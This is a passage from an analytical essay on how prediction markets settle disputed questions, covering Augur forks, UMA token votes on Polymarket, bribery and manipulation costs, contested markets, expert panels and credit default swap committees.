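Paul Sztorc, who designed an early blockchain-based prediction market, proposed making every voter post a large deposit, with more of it at risk when the vote is close. If voters on the losing side could forfeit $1,000 each, the bribe in the example would have to be $1,011 and the attacker would need to set aside $50,550. Buterin considers this the simplest improvement. It limits the attack to people with a great deal of money, though voters still have an incentive to take the bribe.

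In another proposal, each round of voting decides who deserved a reward in the previous round, so that an attacker would have to corrupt all future rounds as well. Kleros' appeals use a limited form of this. Buterin objects that an attacker could corrupt a single distant round by paying everyone in it. Voters in the round before would expect this and adjust their votes, and so on back to the first round.

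Voters could also try to cheat the briber. If 51% voted for the truth and 49% for the false answer, the truth would win and the 49% would collect the bribe. But everyone would rather be among the 49%, and if too many voters switched to the false answer, it would win and the briber would owe nothing.

The decision-theory discussion on LessWrong, *link the p epsilon attack precommitment in cryptoeconomics*, considers whether voters might refuse the bribe because they know others are reasoning the same way. One commenter replies that this works best for people who know they think alike, such as clones or software copies, and that real voters don't know this. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* is more optimistic and argues that even the basic voting game may be somewhat resistant to bribery, for example because traders who hold the true outcome could offer a competing bribe.

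Augur's fork is a stronger defense because the reward no longer depends only on which side wins. REP in the true universe can keep its value even if most tokens go to the false one, so a briber would have to cover each token's value as well as a voting fee. The defense still requires traders to agree on which universe is true and move there.

Buterin points out that Bitcoin's method of agreeing on transactions is vulnerable to the same kind of bribe but has survived in practice, possibly because enough participants are honest for an attacker to doubt success. This is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that a small token would survive. *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) explains that such systems can resist attackers up to a certain size, but an attack by someone large enough to succeed costs nothing.

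### Ambiguous questions and deliberate traps

Bonds work best when one answer is clearly true. One of Augur's largest early markets asked which party would control the US House after the 2018 midterm elections. The Democrats won in November, but the market ended in December, and the Republicans kept control until new members took their seats on January 3, 2019. Someone going by the title would answer "Democrats", while someone going by the end date could answer "Republicans", and staking more money on either reading wouldn't make it more valid.

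The prediction site TradeSports had a similar problem in 2006 with a market on whether North Korea would fire a missile that landed outside its airspace. North Korea did so, but the US Department of Defense, the source named in the contract, had not confirmed it, so TradeSports ruled that the conditions had not been met. TradeSports could impose a single ruling, but in an Augur fork, honest people could split between two universes, and REP might keep some value in both.

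Augur resolves ambiguous questions as Invalid, which pays the same for every contract. Some creators exploited this by writing flawed markets on purpose. Suppose a creator includes a contradictory end date in a market on an unlikely event and buys 10,000 Yes contracts at 5 cents. If REP holders notice the mistake and rule the market invalid, each Yes contract pays 50 cents and the creator makes $4,500. The creator loses a validity bond, but that deters fraud only if the bond is larger than the profit. People who bought No at 95 cents lose almost half their money, even though the event never happened.

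Peterson and colleagues describe a worse trap, in which the creator names a personal website as the resolution source and changes it after every report. Honest challengers check the site and post a bond, then find that the site now supports the opposite answer, so some of them lose money whichever answer becomes final. An AI lab could do the same on a question that relied on its blog. REP holders can't safely ignore such a market, because a fork would force all of them to choose a side.

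### The 2026 fork and current use

Augur ran for years without a fork. Micah Zoltu, who co-wrote its white paper, wanted to test the procedure and remove holders who were no longer paying attention. By October 2025, he had raised 200,000 REP for a deliberate attack, whose backers knew they would lose their tokens. Omelchenko's *REP Jumps 50% in a Week as Dev Gets Community Support* reports Zoltu's explanation that nobody had done this before because it is generally unprofitable by design. Augur had no active markets at the time, and its old interface no longer loaded properly.

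The test used a market about NASA's Artemis II moon mission. Augur's *Phase 1* describes an eight-week contest in which REP holders could profit by posting bonds against the attacker until one side ran out of capital or a fork began. Coindar's *Augur (REP) Feed* gave June 4 as the expected fork date. The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets’ Biggest Unanswered Question* reported that holders were moving their tokens in July 2026.

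According to that article, a syndicated piece that reads like promotion, the test took place under real economic pressure. The holders' tokens were at risk, but the attacker had announced the plan a year earlier, expected to lose and had no large bet to win. The test could show whether the software worked and whether holders were paying attention, but not how they would respond to a secret attacker offering bribes.

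CoinGecko now lists a token called REPV2_YES_1, which suggests that the Yes universe won. Its supply is 6.5 million, about 60% of the original 11 million REP, so about 40% of the tokens apparently did not move to that universe. All the listed tokens are worth about $5 million, enough to protect about $670,000 of open interest under the white paper's original rule. A challenger might also struggle to buy tokens for a bond, since only $242 worth traded in a day.

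The Lituus Foundation, which oversees Augur's development, has proposed a new version that would auction newly created REP after a fork. An attacker would then have to buy a dominant share twice, according to The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi*. This would make an attack more expensive, but the protection would still depend on the value of a token that few people trade.

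Reality.eth and Kleros have mostly served smaller prediction markets, such as Omen, and the governance of blockchain projects. The largest AI markets have settled in other ways. Kalshi's staff decide how its contracts resolve, and Polymarket has relied on UMA, where a single challenge can send an answer to a vote.

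## Optimistic oracles and token-holder votes

UMA is an optimistic oracle, so nobody has to investigate a proposed answer unless somebody puts up money to dispute it. On Polymarket, a second dispute sends the question to a vote by holders of UMA's token, which decides who gets paid.

### From a proposal to a vote

Suppose Polymarket has a market on the antibiotic question and a lab has just published its blog post. A proposer answers Yes and posts a bond, typically $750. Other people then have two hours to dispute it. If nobody does, the market resolves Yes, each Yes contract pays $1, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. Polymarket warns that someone who proposes a wrong answer, or a right one too early, loses the entire bond.

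A trader who thinks the lab's chemists helped too much can dispute the proposal by posting $750. This first dispute sets the proposal aside, and someone has to propose an answer again. If someone disputes the second answer too, people have 24 to 48 hours to post evidence on UMA's Discord server, and token holders then vote for about 48 hours. A disputed market takes four to six days in all to resolve.

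Token holders vote on the first proposal too, but the market doesn't use that result, according to the blockchain security company OpenZeppelin's (2026) audit of the software that connects UMA to Polymarket's newest contracts. The extra round helps when a proposal is premature. If someone proposes Yes a day before the lab's announcement, voters can find that the first answer came too early while the market waits for a better one.

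Each voter's weight is the number of UMA tokens they have staked. Voters submit their answers in a form nobody else can read, and reveal them only after submissions close. Late voters therefore can't copy early ones, although large holders can still say on Discord how they intend to vote. An answer needs 65% of the vote to win.

Voters who miss a vote or back the losing answer forfeit a small part of their staked tokens. If the penalty is 0.1%, a voter with $1 million staked loses $1,000 by backing the losing answer. But if the same voter holds 100,000 contracts, the ruling is worth $100,000 to them. Because the penalty depends only on which answer wins, honest voters lose tokens when a false answer wins, and bribery exploits this weakness.

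The bond works well against careless proposals. If the reward for a correct proposal were $5 and somebody disputed every mistake, a proposer would need to be right more than 99.3% of the time to make money. The bond does much less to stop a trader who is about to lose a large bet. Someone with 100,000 losing contracts can force a vote by disputing two correct proposals, which risks $1,500 and is profitable on average if the chance of a wrong ruling is above about 1.5%.

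### How often people dispute an outcome

Disputes are rare. Jia, Zhou and colleagues matched Polymarket's trading records with UMA's records in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) and found 2,358 disputed markets, less than 1% of those UMA had settled. They also counted individual events up to September 1, 2026, and found 4,334 disputes among 2,123,464 proposals, or about one in 490. A single market can be disputed more than once.

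These rates are reassuring about the average market, which is easy to settle. Sports and cryptocurrency are by far the largest categories in the data, and a question about a football score or the price of bitcoin rarely leaves much to argue about. Whether an AI system worked "without human help" is more open to argument, and the overall rate is a poor guide to how often people would contest such a question.

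The number of disputes has also grown with the platform. More than 1,150 Polymarket markets had gone to arbitration by mid-May 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026).

Most challenges correct a proposer who acted too soon. Over half of the 3,323 votes that Liu and colleagues reviewed ended in "Too early". Voters had to judge the outcome itself in the remaining cases, slightly less than half, and they chose Yes in 823, No in 640 and "Unknown" in 68.

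Trading usually continues during a dispute. Jia and colleagues found that people traded in 2,347 disputed markets within 24 hours of the first dispute. The median market had its first new trade within an hour, and activity peaked around the seventh hour. Continued trading lets traders react to new evidence, but it also lets a large token holder buy contracts and then vote on how they resolve. Scrambling the votes hides that holder's plans from everyone else, which makes the plans more valuable as inside information.

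### Who may propose an outcome

Polymarket now restricts most of its markets to proposers on an approved list, according to the unofficial Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist*, though Polymarket's own guide still says that anyone can propose an outcome. Anyone may still dispute a proposed outcome. The restriction followed *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025), which proposed a new oracle contract for UMA that Polymarket would manage, with disputes still going to UMA's voters. UMA's token holders approved it on August 6, 2025, as reported in The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*.

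Risk Labs, the organization behind UMA, manages the default list. Under UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*, an address qualifies if it has made at least five proposals in the past six months and more than 95% of them were accurate. Newcomers can build a record on markets without the restriction. The list started with 37 addresses in September 2025 and had 177 by November, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025).

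UMA reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month. Comparing one month with another gives weak evidence, but earlier figures make the result credible. Polymarket Guide's *The Proposer Whitelist* reports that in the three months before the change, proposers on the first list made 96% of all proposals and were right 99.7% of the time, while everyone else was right 85.8% of the time. Everyone else therefore made about two-thirds of the mistakes with only 4% of the proposals, so excluding them should have had roughly the effect UMA reported.

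The list addresses honest mistakes at the first step but does not change who votes. If UMA measures proposals against its own final rulings, which seems the only practical way, the list also rewards proposers who correctly predict a false ruling, because their proposals count as accurate.

Polymarket has since stopped using UMA for markets on whether an asset's price will go up or down. These now settle automatically on a time-weighted average price from Chainlink, a company that supplies price data to blockchains. Averaging makes it harder to win by moving the price in the last few seconds, because a manipulator has to hold the price there for longer.

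UMA was still settling Polymarket's other prediction markets in late November 2026, but the platform's second-generation contracts make UMA easier to replace. Their OracleAggregator component receives results from any supported reporting system and passes on the final one, according to Polymarket. Polymarket could therefore add another resolver without rebuilding everything else.

The UMA process relies on people with special permissions, although Polymarket describes it as "decentralized, permissionless resolution". OpenZeppelin found that UMA's staff open the requests for an answer, managers can change the bond and challenge window for an individual market, and an authorized resolver has to confirm the final result. A Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can also resolve a market if the UMA process stalls. The software sets no limit on how long a market can remain unresolved. The auditors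 assumed that all these people would act honestly, so the audit gives no assurance about what happens if one doesn't.

### What it costs to buy a false ruling

An attacker who buys N contracts at an average price of p and then secures a false ruling gains N(1 − p). The attack pays if

N(1 − p) > C

where C is the cost of controlling the vote. Suppose No contracts in the antibiotic market have fallen to 3 cents after the lab's announcement, and someone buys 5 million of them for $150,000. A false No turns them into $5 million, a gain of $4.85 million.

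The attacker could get control by buying 65% of the voters' tokens, which would cost $4.55 million if all the tokens were worth $7 million. Even if the false ruling made those tokens worthless, the attacker would make a $300,000 profit. If the tokens kept half their value, the profit would be about $2.6 million.

Liu and colleagues calculated that voters would have to put about $7.7 million worth of tokens at risk to protect a market with $5 million in open interest, because 65% of $7.7 million is about $5 million. On some of the dates they examined, all of UMA's voters together had less than $7.7 million in tokens.

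In practice, buying most of a token's supply would push its price up sharply, and many holders might refuse to sell. The attacker would also need people willing to sell 5 million contracts at 3 cents, and such a large purchase would attract attention. An attack would cost much less for someone who already owns a lot of tokens, because they don't have to buy control from scratch and lose only the value their existing tokens lose after the attack.

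The attack can be profitable even if it is unlikely to succeed. With a 10% chance of a false ruling, the 5 million contracts are worth $500,000 on average. They cost $150,000 to buy, so the attacker can expect a profit if influencing the vote costs less than $350,000.

UMA relies partly on the idea that a corrupt ruling would lower the value of its token, which gives holders a reason to protect its reputation. This does deter corruption, but the penalty is poorly matched to what a voter could gain. Suppose a false ruling makes a $7 million pool of tokens lose 10% of its value. A voter with 30% of the tokens loses $210,000, and the other voters lose the remaining $490,000. The voter's loss doesn't depend on the size of the bet, and none of it goes to the traders who lost because of the false ruling.

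Liu and colleagues compared the open interest in 3,029 challenged markets with the value of the voters' tokens at the time. In 24 of them, the protection required was greater than everything the voters had staked. UMA therefore sometimes rules on more money than its tokens can protect, although this doesn't show that anyone attacked those markets. An attacker could have made the full open interest as profit only by buying every losing contract almost for free.

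### The Ukraine minerals market

The most serious accusation of manipulation concerns a March 2025 market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Its trading volume was about $7 million. Somebody proposed resolving it to Yes before any qualifying agreement existed. Somebody else challenged the proposal, but the token holders voted for Yes and the market paid out. The two governments signed a deal on April 30, a month after the deadline.

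The title was somewhat ambiguous, because "agree" can mean less than "sign", and officials had announced in February that they had settled the terms of a deal. But that deal fell through before anyone signed. Liu and colleagues treat the ruling as plainly wrong and use it as their main example of a failed settlement.

Traders accused one large holder of casting about 5 million tokens, roughly a quarter of the votes, through three accounts. Polymarket called the episode an unprecedented governance attack but refused to give refunds, saying the market itself had not failed. That distinction is hard for a trader to accept, since Polymarket had chosen the process that produced the result.

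A quarter of the vote is also well short of 65%, so if that threshold applied, other voters with at least 40% must have chosen Yes. Some may have had bets of their own, but others may have expected Yes to win and wanted to avoid the penalty. It is therefore much clearer that the result was false than why voters chose it. To prove manipulation, an investigator would need to show that the large holder stood to profit from Yes or had arranged the result with somebody who did.

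### When the voters disagree about the rules

In June 2026, UMA's voters ruled on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, had sold any of it by a deadline. "No" won with 98.6% of the vote, although Strategy had sold bitcoin in May, before the deadline. The company disclosed the sale only after the deadline.

A majority of that size makes it unlikely that one or two large holders imposed the result. It doesn't prove that the result was correct, because voters who expect a landslide have an incentive to vote with the majority. Strategy had sold bitcoin, so No was wrong if the question was simply whether it had, but right if the market required public evidence of a sale by the deadline. Liu and colleagues classify the case as a dispute about interpretation.

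Traders sued Polymarket over the ruling in July, alleging that the process central to its business is open to manipulation (Vigna, 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*). The allegation is unproven, and the near-unanimous vote fits a dispute over wording at least as well as it fits manipulation.

The same problem could easily arise with AI. A model might pass a danger threshold in May, and the lab might publish the result in June. A question with a May 31 deadline should state whether the date of the result or of the announcement counts. If the date of the result counts, the question also needs a waiting period before the market pays out, so that the evidence has time to appear.

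Polymarket asked whether President Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025, and people traded more than $200 million on the answer. In June he appeared at a NATO summit in a matching black jacket and trousers. Several news outlets called the outfit a suit, while others thought its cut and his shoes made it less formal. The token holders ruled No. The market needed a definition of "suit", or a named person to decide what counted as one. Better evidence would not have helped, because everyone could already see the photographs. Some traders suspected that large holders had voted for their own bets, but a voter with no bet could honestly have chosen either side.

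A year later, a much more important market had a similar problem. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement met the market's requirement of a "permanent" peace deal. Whether a deal will last may not be clear until long after traders expect to be paid, so the voters had to decide whether "permanent" referred to the deal's wording or to how long it would actually hold.

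Polymarket can clarify its rules after trading has begun by publishing "additional context". It says that these notes can't change a question's fundamental intent, and that voters should consider them. But according to OpenZeppelin, the notes are informational and do not change the value that voters decide through UMA's software. Anonymous voters therefore make the final decision on how to interpret a question that Polymarket wrote and clarified.

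This division of labor was especially awkward when the question was about Polymarket itself. Traders bet more than $59 million on whether the company would launch its US platform by the end of 2025. In November, Polymarket quietly opened the platform to a small group of testers, and traders argued about whether that made it "live". The question went to a token vote in December, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). An outside vote was better than letting Polymarket judge its own launch, but Polymarket still controlled the event, the evidence and any clarification.

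AI companies also release models in stages, which may start with selected testers, then add paying customers, then everyone. A market on whether a lab will "release" a model by a certain date can therefore plausibly resolve either way unless its rules specify who must have access. The lab can choose a stage that meets one reading of "release" but not another, whether or not it has the bet in mind.

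### Voters who have bet on the outcome

A Wall Street Journal analysis in May 2026 found that at least 60% of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts, Chepkova reports. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. That share probably undercounts conflicts of interest, because voters can bet through accounts that nobody has linked to their voting wallets. The ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes in most disputes, so a few people could come close to deciding a case.

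People who vote for their own bet may be honest, since someone who reads the rules and concludes that the answer is Yes has a reason both to buy Yes and to vote for it. The order of events would help distinguish honest votes from self-interested ones. Someone who bought Yes months earlier and then voted for it against strong evidence looks more suspicious than someone who studied the dispute, made up their mind and placed a small bet. Recounting each vote without the interested voters would also help. If the same answer still had 65%, their votes did not change the result.

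A prominent voter known as Scout admitted to the Journal that they regularly voted on markets in which they held positions, and defended the practice by arguing that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". UMA.rocks, a group of UMA voters, removed Scout over allegations of market manipulation.

Scout is right that someone who has followed a market for weeks will often know its rules and history better than a token holder who first opens the page during the vote. Traders also have a good reason to find obscure evidence. These are reasons to let traders submit evidence, which anyone can already do on Discord, but they don't show that traders should also vote on it.

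A platform can also pay informed voters who have no bet on the outcome. Liu and colleagues assume that checking a typical dispute takes a person 5 to 20 minutes at $12 an hour, which would cost $1 to $4, but a difficult AI question could take days. Still, Metaculus and Kalshi have staff who rule on questions, and there is no reason to think that only people with money at risk can understand the rules.

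UMA would struggle to ban voters who have bet on the outcome. Wallets are anonymous, so a voter could place the bet from a second wallet or through a friend. A disclosure rule would mostly identify voters who chose to comply. Polymarket could reduce the conflict of interest more reliably by stopping trading once a dispute reaches a vote, although this would prevent traders from exiting their positions and would not address bets placed earlier.

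Some critics think Polymarket should resolve disputes itself again. The investor Nic Carter says this "should be Polymarket's responsibility" and objects to leaving it to anonymous outsiders. Chepkova notes that moving to UMA in 2022 strengthened Polymarket's argument that it ran a decentralized offshore platform outside the CFTC's jurisdiction, so the company had a legal interest in staying out of rulings. Its founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the current process "messy" and promised improvements. UMA responded in 2025 with the list of approved proposers, combined with open disputes and a final vote. This reduces the number of cases that reach the voters but doesn't change the voters' conflicts of interest.

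### Adding a reviewer above the voters

Liu and colleagues published a protocol in November 2026 that keeps the token vote but puts a trusted reviewer above it. Under this protocol, dishonest voters who win could lose every token they committed to the vote, whereas under UMA's rules they lose none.

The protocol first estimates the most an attacker could gain from a false ruling, using the market's open interest. It then calculates how much the voters must put at risk:

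r = π / α

where π is the possible gain and α is the share of the vote needed to win. For a market with $5 million in open interest and a 65% threshold, r is about $7.7 million. Anyone who controls 65% of those tokens has at least $5 million to lose, so a false ruling can't pay. If the voters don't commit enough, the market has to wait, or the reviewer can settle it directly.

Voters can use the same tokens to back several markets, within limits. Suppose someone with $1 million in tokens is the only voter on two markets that need $600,000 each. Either market would be safe alone, but together they need $1.2 million, and a voter who corrupted both could lose only $1 million. The protocol would therefore postpone one of them.

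After the vote, the market pays out at once, but the winning voters' tokens stay locked for a period in which anyone who thinks the ruling was wrong can post a bond and appeal to the reviewer. If the reviewer agrees, the payout still stands, but the voters who backed the false answer lose their tokens, and the money goes towards compensating the traders they harmed. The simulation uses a 48-hour lock, but the best length is left open, since a longer lock gives people more time to appeal but keeps the tokens from protecting other markets.

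Traders who hold the right contracts would thus depend on compensation. In theory, the tokens taken from the guilty voters should cover the loss, but a scandal large enough to trigger the penalty could also lower the token's price. Compensation would be safer if voters had to lock up dollars or another asset whose value didn't depend on trust in the protocol.

To encourage participation, the protocol offers a fixed reward for each market and divides it among voters in proportion to the tokens they commit. Suppose the reward is $100 and checking the outcome costs each voter $4. A voter who supplies 20% of the tokens gets $20, which more than covers the cost, but one who supplies 1% gets $1 and is better off not taking part.

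Liu and colleagues estimated the necessary rewards by running 1,000 simulations for each past market that UMA's voters could have protected. They varied the average cost of checking an answer from $0.20, for a voter helped by AI, to $4, for a longer human check.

| Average cost of checking | Reward sufficient for 99% of markets |
|---|---|
| $0.20 | about $20 |
| $1 | about $120 |
| $4 | about $480 |

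Even the highest of these rewards is less than one forfeited $750 bond, so the protocol looks affordable, but costs rise when many disputes arrive together. In a separate simulation of whole batches of markets, with checks costing $4 on average, 95% of batches needed $500 or less, while the most expensive 1% needed more than $4,000.

The rewards are low partly because the protocol often needs only one or a few large voters. That is efficient, but a single person could decide a small market. The protocol would rely entirely on the fear of losing tokens to keep that person honest, and that fear depends on the reviewer. UMA's concentration of votes would remain, and might get worse.

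The security proof relies on the strong assumptions that somebody appeals every manipulated ruling before the tokens unlock and that the reviewer always punishes the right voters. If the reviewer caught only half of all false rulings, an attacker's expected loss would halve, and voters on the $5 million market would need to commit about $15.4 million instead of $7.7 million. A reviewer who took bribes could protect the attackers or punish honest voters. The reviewer has much less work than Kalshi's staff, but users must trust the reviewer just as much in the cases that matter most.

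As with Augur, open interest does not include what a ruling is worth to an AI lab. In a small market about a dangerous capability, the protocol might require voters to risk only a few thousand dollars when the lab has millions at stake.

Liu and colleagues designed the protocol for questions with a definite answer that voters can check from public evidence. They exclude ambiguous markets, citing those on Strategy's bitcoin and Zelenskyy's suit. Taking tokens from voters for a wrong answer makes no sense if reasonable people can defend either reading. The researchers recommend clearer wording, explicit sources and cutoff times, and rules for unusual cases. Someone has to write all of these before a dispute begins.

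## Expert panels

Liu and colleagues' protocol leaves out questions that reasonable people can read in two ways. An expert panel is well suited to these questions because its members rule by their own judgment. Unlike anonymous token holders, they can also sign confidentiality agreements and see evidence that a company would never show the public. In the antibiotic case, panel members could read the lab's logs and ask its chemists how many of the model's suggestions they had thrown out.

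### How to build a panel

Who appoints the members may matter more than any later rule. A lab that picks the whole panel can bias it without bribing anyone, by choosing experts who already think highly of its models. Two people with a bet can each name one member and let those two choose a third. A platform can keep a list of qualified people and select from it when a dispute comes up. Kleros draws its jurors at random, which stops anyone from hand-picking them but doesn't ensure that they know the subject.

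Someone also decides which cases reach the panel and what its members read. Experts have little time, so an organizer may prepare a file. If the file omits relevant evidence, such as chemists' notebooks, honest members can all give the same wrong answer. The risk is smaller if both sides may submit arguments that everyone can read.

A simple majority always produces a ruling if the number of voters is odd. Requiring a larger majority prevents some wrong rulings but can leave the panel without a ruling. The rules must provide for that case, for example by sending the question to another body or annulling it.

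A panel member with a stake in the outcome should normally step aside. This is hard in AI because many of the people who understand the most advanced models have worked for a lab, own shares in one or have a public forecast to defend. Excluding all of them would deprive the panel of much of the available expertise.

Published reasons let outsiders check how the panel read the criteria and help the next question writer avoid the same problem. They also make an appeal worthwhile, because the losing side can point to a specific mistake. Appeals work best when they are heard by people who didn't make the original ruling, but Metaculus' administrators judge objections to their own rulings.

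### What five judges add to one

Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

If one judge has a bet and always votes for the wrong answer, at least three of the other four must be right for the panel to rule correctly. The chance of a correct ruling falls to 82%, hardly better than asking one honest judge. With two such judges, the other three must all be right, which happens 51% of the time.

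Requiring four votes out of five changes the results considerably:

| Judges who always vote wrongly | Majority: correct | Majority: wrong | Four of five: correct | Four of five: wrong | Four of five: no ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94.2% | 5.8% | 73.7% | 0.7% | 25.6% |
| one | 81.9% | 18.1% | 41.0% | 2.7% | 56.3% |
| two | 51.2% | 48.8% | 0% | 10.4% | 89.6% |

The stricter rule prevents most false rulings, but two corrupt judges can stop the panel from ever ruling correctly, so the rule is useful mainly when a good second body can take over. A user in Metaculus' *Self-resolving question methods* proposes an even stricter rule, under which a three-person panel resolves a question only if all three judges agree. If each judge is right 80% of the time, such a panel would give a wrong answer less than 1% of the time but leave 48% of questions unscored.

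Recusal has a similar effect. If the interested judge steps aside and nobody replaces them, the remaining four rule correctly 82% of the time, as before, but they tie in 15% of cases and are wrong in only 3%, instead of 18%. Replacing the judge brings the chance of a correct ruling back to 94%.

A judge with a financial stake votes for whichever answer pays. When that answer is correct, the panel is right 97% of the time, slightly more often than an honest panel. If the paying answer is correct half the time, the panel is right about 90% of the time overall, which looks respectable. Auditors should therefore look separately at the cases where the correct answer would have cost a member money.

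Shared errors do as much harm as a corrupt member and are harder to notice. Suppose the evidence misleads every judge in 10% of cases, and each judge is right 89% of the time in the rest, or about 80% overall. A majority of five judges is then right in 89% of cases, compared with 94% if their errors were independent, and even a thousand judges could not exceed 90%. Experts who trained in the same field, read the same briefing or follow one marking scheme, as Olympiad coordinators do, will share some mistakes. Adding another expert of the same kind therefore helps a panel less than adding one who would make different mistakes.

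*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) compared the financial interests declared by 1,379 advisers to the US drug regulator with 15,739 votes they cast between 1997 and 2011. According to the summary in RAPS's *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees*, advisers with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review tended to vote in its favor, while advisers who also had ties to other companies showed no such bias. On an AI panel, a consultant who works for one lab might therefore pose a greater risk of bias than one who works for five. The comparison is limited, though, because drug advisers only make recommendations.

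### The banks that rule on their own contracts

In finance, panels whose members have a stake in the outcome have ruled on credit default swaps since 2009. These swaps work somewhat like prediction-market contracts. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if a named company or government suffers a "credit event", such as a bankruptcy or a forced change to its debts. The two parties to a contract once had to agree on whether a credit event had happened. Now a regional Determinations Committee decides for everyone.

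According to IFR's *Regulators keen to make CDS panel 'completely independent'* (2025), the credit default swap market is worth about $9 trillion, and the committees were meant to have members from ten banks and five investment managers. These firms often hold the contracts they rule on. Supporters of the design thought people who knew the market and had an interest in its future would decide faster than a court. To limit abuse, the firms send lawyers instead of traders, a ruling needs 80% of the votes, and an inconclusive vote goes to outside lawyers for review.

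Fewer firms now want to serve on the Determinations Committees. DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026) lists seven banks that vote in every region, an eighth that votes in most, and three investment firms: Citadel, Elliott and PIMCO. Three votes can block a ruling on a committee of 11, compared with four on a committee of 15.

#### Novo Banco

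The European committee's best-documented dispute began with the failure of a Portuguese bank, Banco Espírito Santo. In August 2014 the Bank of Portugal split it into a "bad bank", which kept the old name, and a "good bank" called Novo Banco. On December 29, 2015, the central bank moved five senior bonds from Novo Banco back to the bad bank. The bondholders were now unlikely to get all their money back, and some of them had bought swaps on Novo Banco as protection.

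Whether those swaps paid out depended on a recently written definition of "governmental intervention". It covered a "mandatory cancellation, conversion or exchange" of a debt and any event with "an analogous effect", but did not list moving a bond to a different debtor. The committee received the question on December 30 and voted 11 to 4 for No on January 12, 2016. According to Euromoney's *Portugal problem stumps Isda*, a ruling needed 12 of the 15 votes, so No fell one short.

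The question went to external review, but the committee had no reviewers ready. It asked for nominations the day after the vote and met to choose a panel six days later (Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, 2016). The reviewers, a retired judge and two senior barristers, read written arguments from both sides and held a hearing, which anyone could later watch on video. They ruled 47 days after the question arrived, on February 15.

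Beltrami, Hapgood and Rix (2016), in *Novo Banco External Review*, had to decide which side had the "better answer", and all three chose No. They reasoned that the bonds still existed on the same terms, so nobody had canceled, converted or exchanged them. They also argued that the drafters must have left "transfer" out of the line at issue on purpose, because they had used it in the line just above for a change in who owns a bond.

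The Yes side's best argument was that the Bank of Portugal could have left bondholders in the same position by making them swap their old bonds for new ones issued by the bad bank, which would have counted as an exchange. The reviewers replied that if every event with the same result counted, the catch-all phrase would make the careful list above it pointless.

According to the law firm Orrick, many people in the industry had thought the clause existed for exactly this kind of loss. Clifford Chance's *Credit Default Swaps, Governmental Intervention and the ISDA Determinations Committee* (2016) notes that some bondholders were left with protection on a bank that no longer owed them anything. But a Yes would have made sellers pay on every standard swap on Novo Banco, which had not defaulted. The reviewers had the better reading of the text, but the text did not match the purpose many traders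 had in mind, as also happened with Polymarket's Olympiad market.

Three lawyers with no position in the market agreed with most of the committee, which is mildly reassuring. Their agreement doesn't show that the committee's members ignored their own positions, because no one can tell from the vote count alone who stood to gain from which answer. The procedure made up for that by letting anyone who suspected the banks read the briefs, watch the hearing and check the reasoning.

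#### Proposals for reform

ISDA, the industry's trade association, hired the law firm Linklaters to review the committees in 2023. Linklaters warned that a single scandal could seriously disrupt the market, though it did not suggest that interests had influenced any decision. It recommended an independent chair, up to two more independent members, published reasons for all important decisions and a separate body to oversee the rules. It also thought it was unfair that the banks on the committees paid all the costs.

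Kramer Levin's *ISDA Opens Consultation on Credit Derivatives DC Review* describes gaps in the existing safeguards. The law firm has often argued before the committees for investors, so it has an interest in the matter, but the gaps are clear. A bank's representative may know how much the bank stands to gain or lose and may discuss the case with its traders before voting. Most members have stricter internal policies, but nobody audits those policies. The review proposed that representatives should not know their firm's position. It also proposed a "not proven" verdict for cases with too little evidence, so that a committee would no longer have to choose between a misleading No and an endless delay.

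According to Kramer Levin's summary, three independent members would together have a veto. That is true if 11 other members vote, since 11 of 14 is less than the 80% required. But the review also recommended 12 ordinary members, and 12 of 15 is exactly 80%, so the ordinary members could outvote all three independents.

So far the industry has changed who writes the rules, but not who votes on cases. In July 2025 the committees voted to create a separate governance committee that may not take part in rulings. ISDA's chief executive, Scott O'Malia, wrote that its first members came from ten sellers' firms, five buyers' firms, two clearing houses and S&P Global. Its interests are therefore similar to those of the committees that rule on cases, which still had no independent members for 2026. Simon Firth, who led Linklaters' review, told an ISDA meeting that regulators would like a completely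 independent panel, and suggested retired judges. Another lawyer at the meeting replied that retired English judges are difficult and expensive to find.

Linklaters' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (2026) would have committees publish a statement of the main factors behind a decision. But the statement would leave out dissenting views unless the voting members unanimously agreed to include them. Under these rules, a single voting member could have kept the four Novo Banco dissenters' arguments out of the statement.

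The same draft would let a committee change some rules during a live case, with 80% of the votes and usually after about a week for public comment. These include any change "in the general interest of the market", which could cover a great deal. ISDA had promised in its *CDS Governance Committee Public Consultation* (2025) that a case would finish under the rules in force when the committee accepted it. That principle was better, especially for a panel whose members may own the contracts in dispute.

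### Councils for AI forecasts

The AI Forecasting Resolution Council, launched in 2019, was meant to give all AI forecasters one shared panel. Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber ran it through their company Parallel with a grant from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. They wanted forecasters to be able to ask four kinds of question that couldn't be settled by looking up a published number.

Counterfactual questions are about what an AI could do if somebody tried. In 2000, a forecaster might have predicted that by 2020 a program would play Othello better than any human after learning only from games against itself. The technology very probably existed by 2020, but nobody had bothered to build the program, so a literal ruling would have been No. An expert panel could instead rule on whether an attempt would almost certainly have succeeded.

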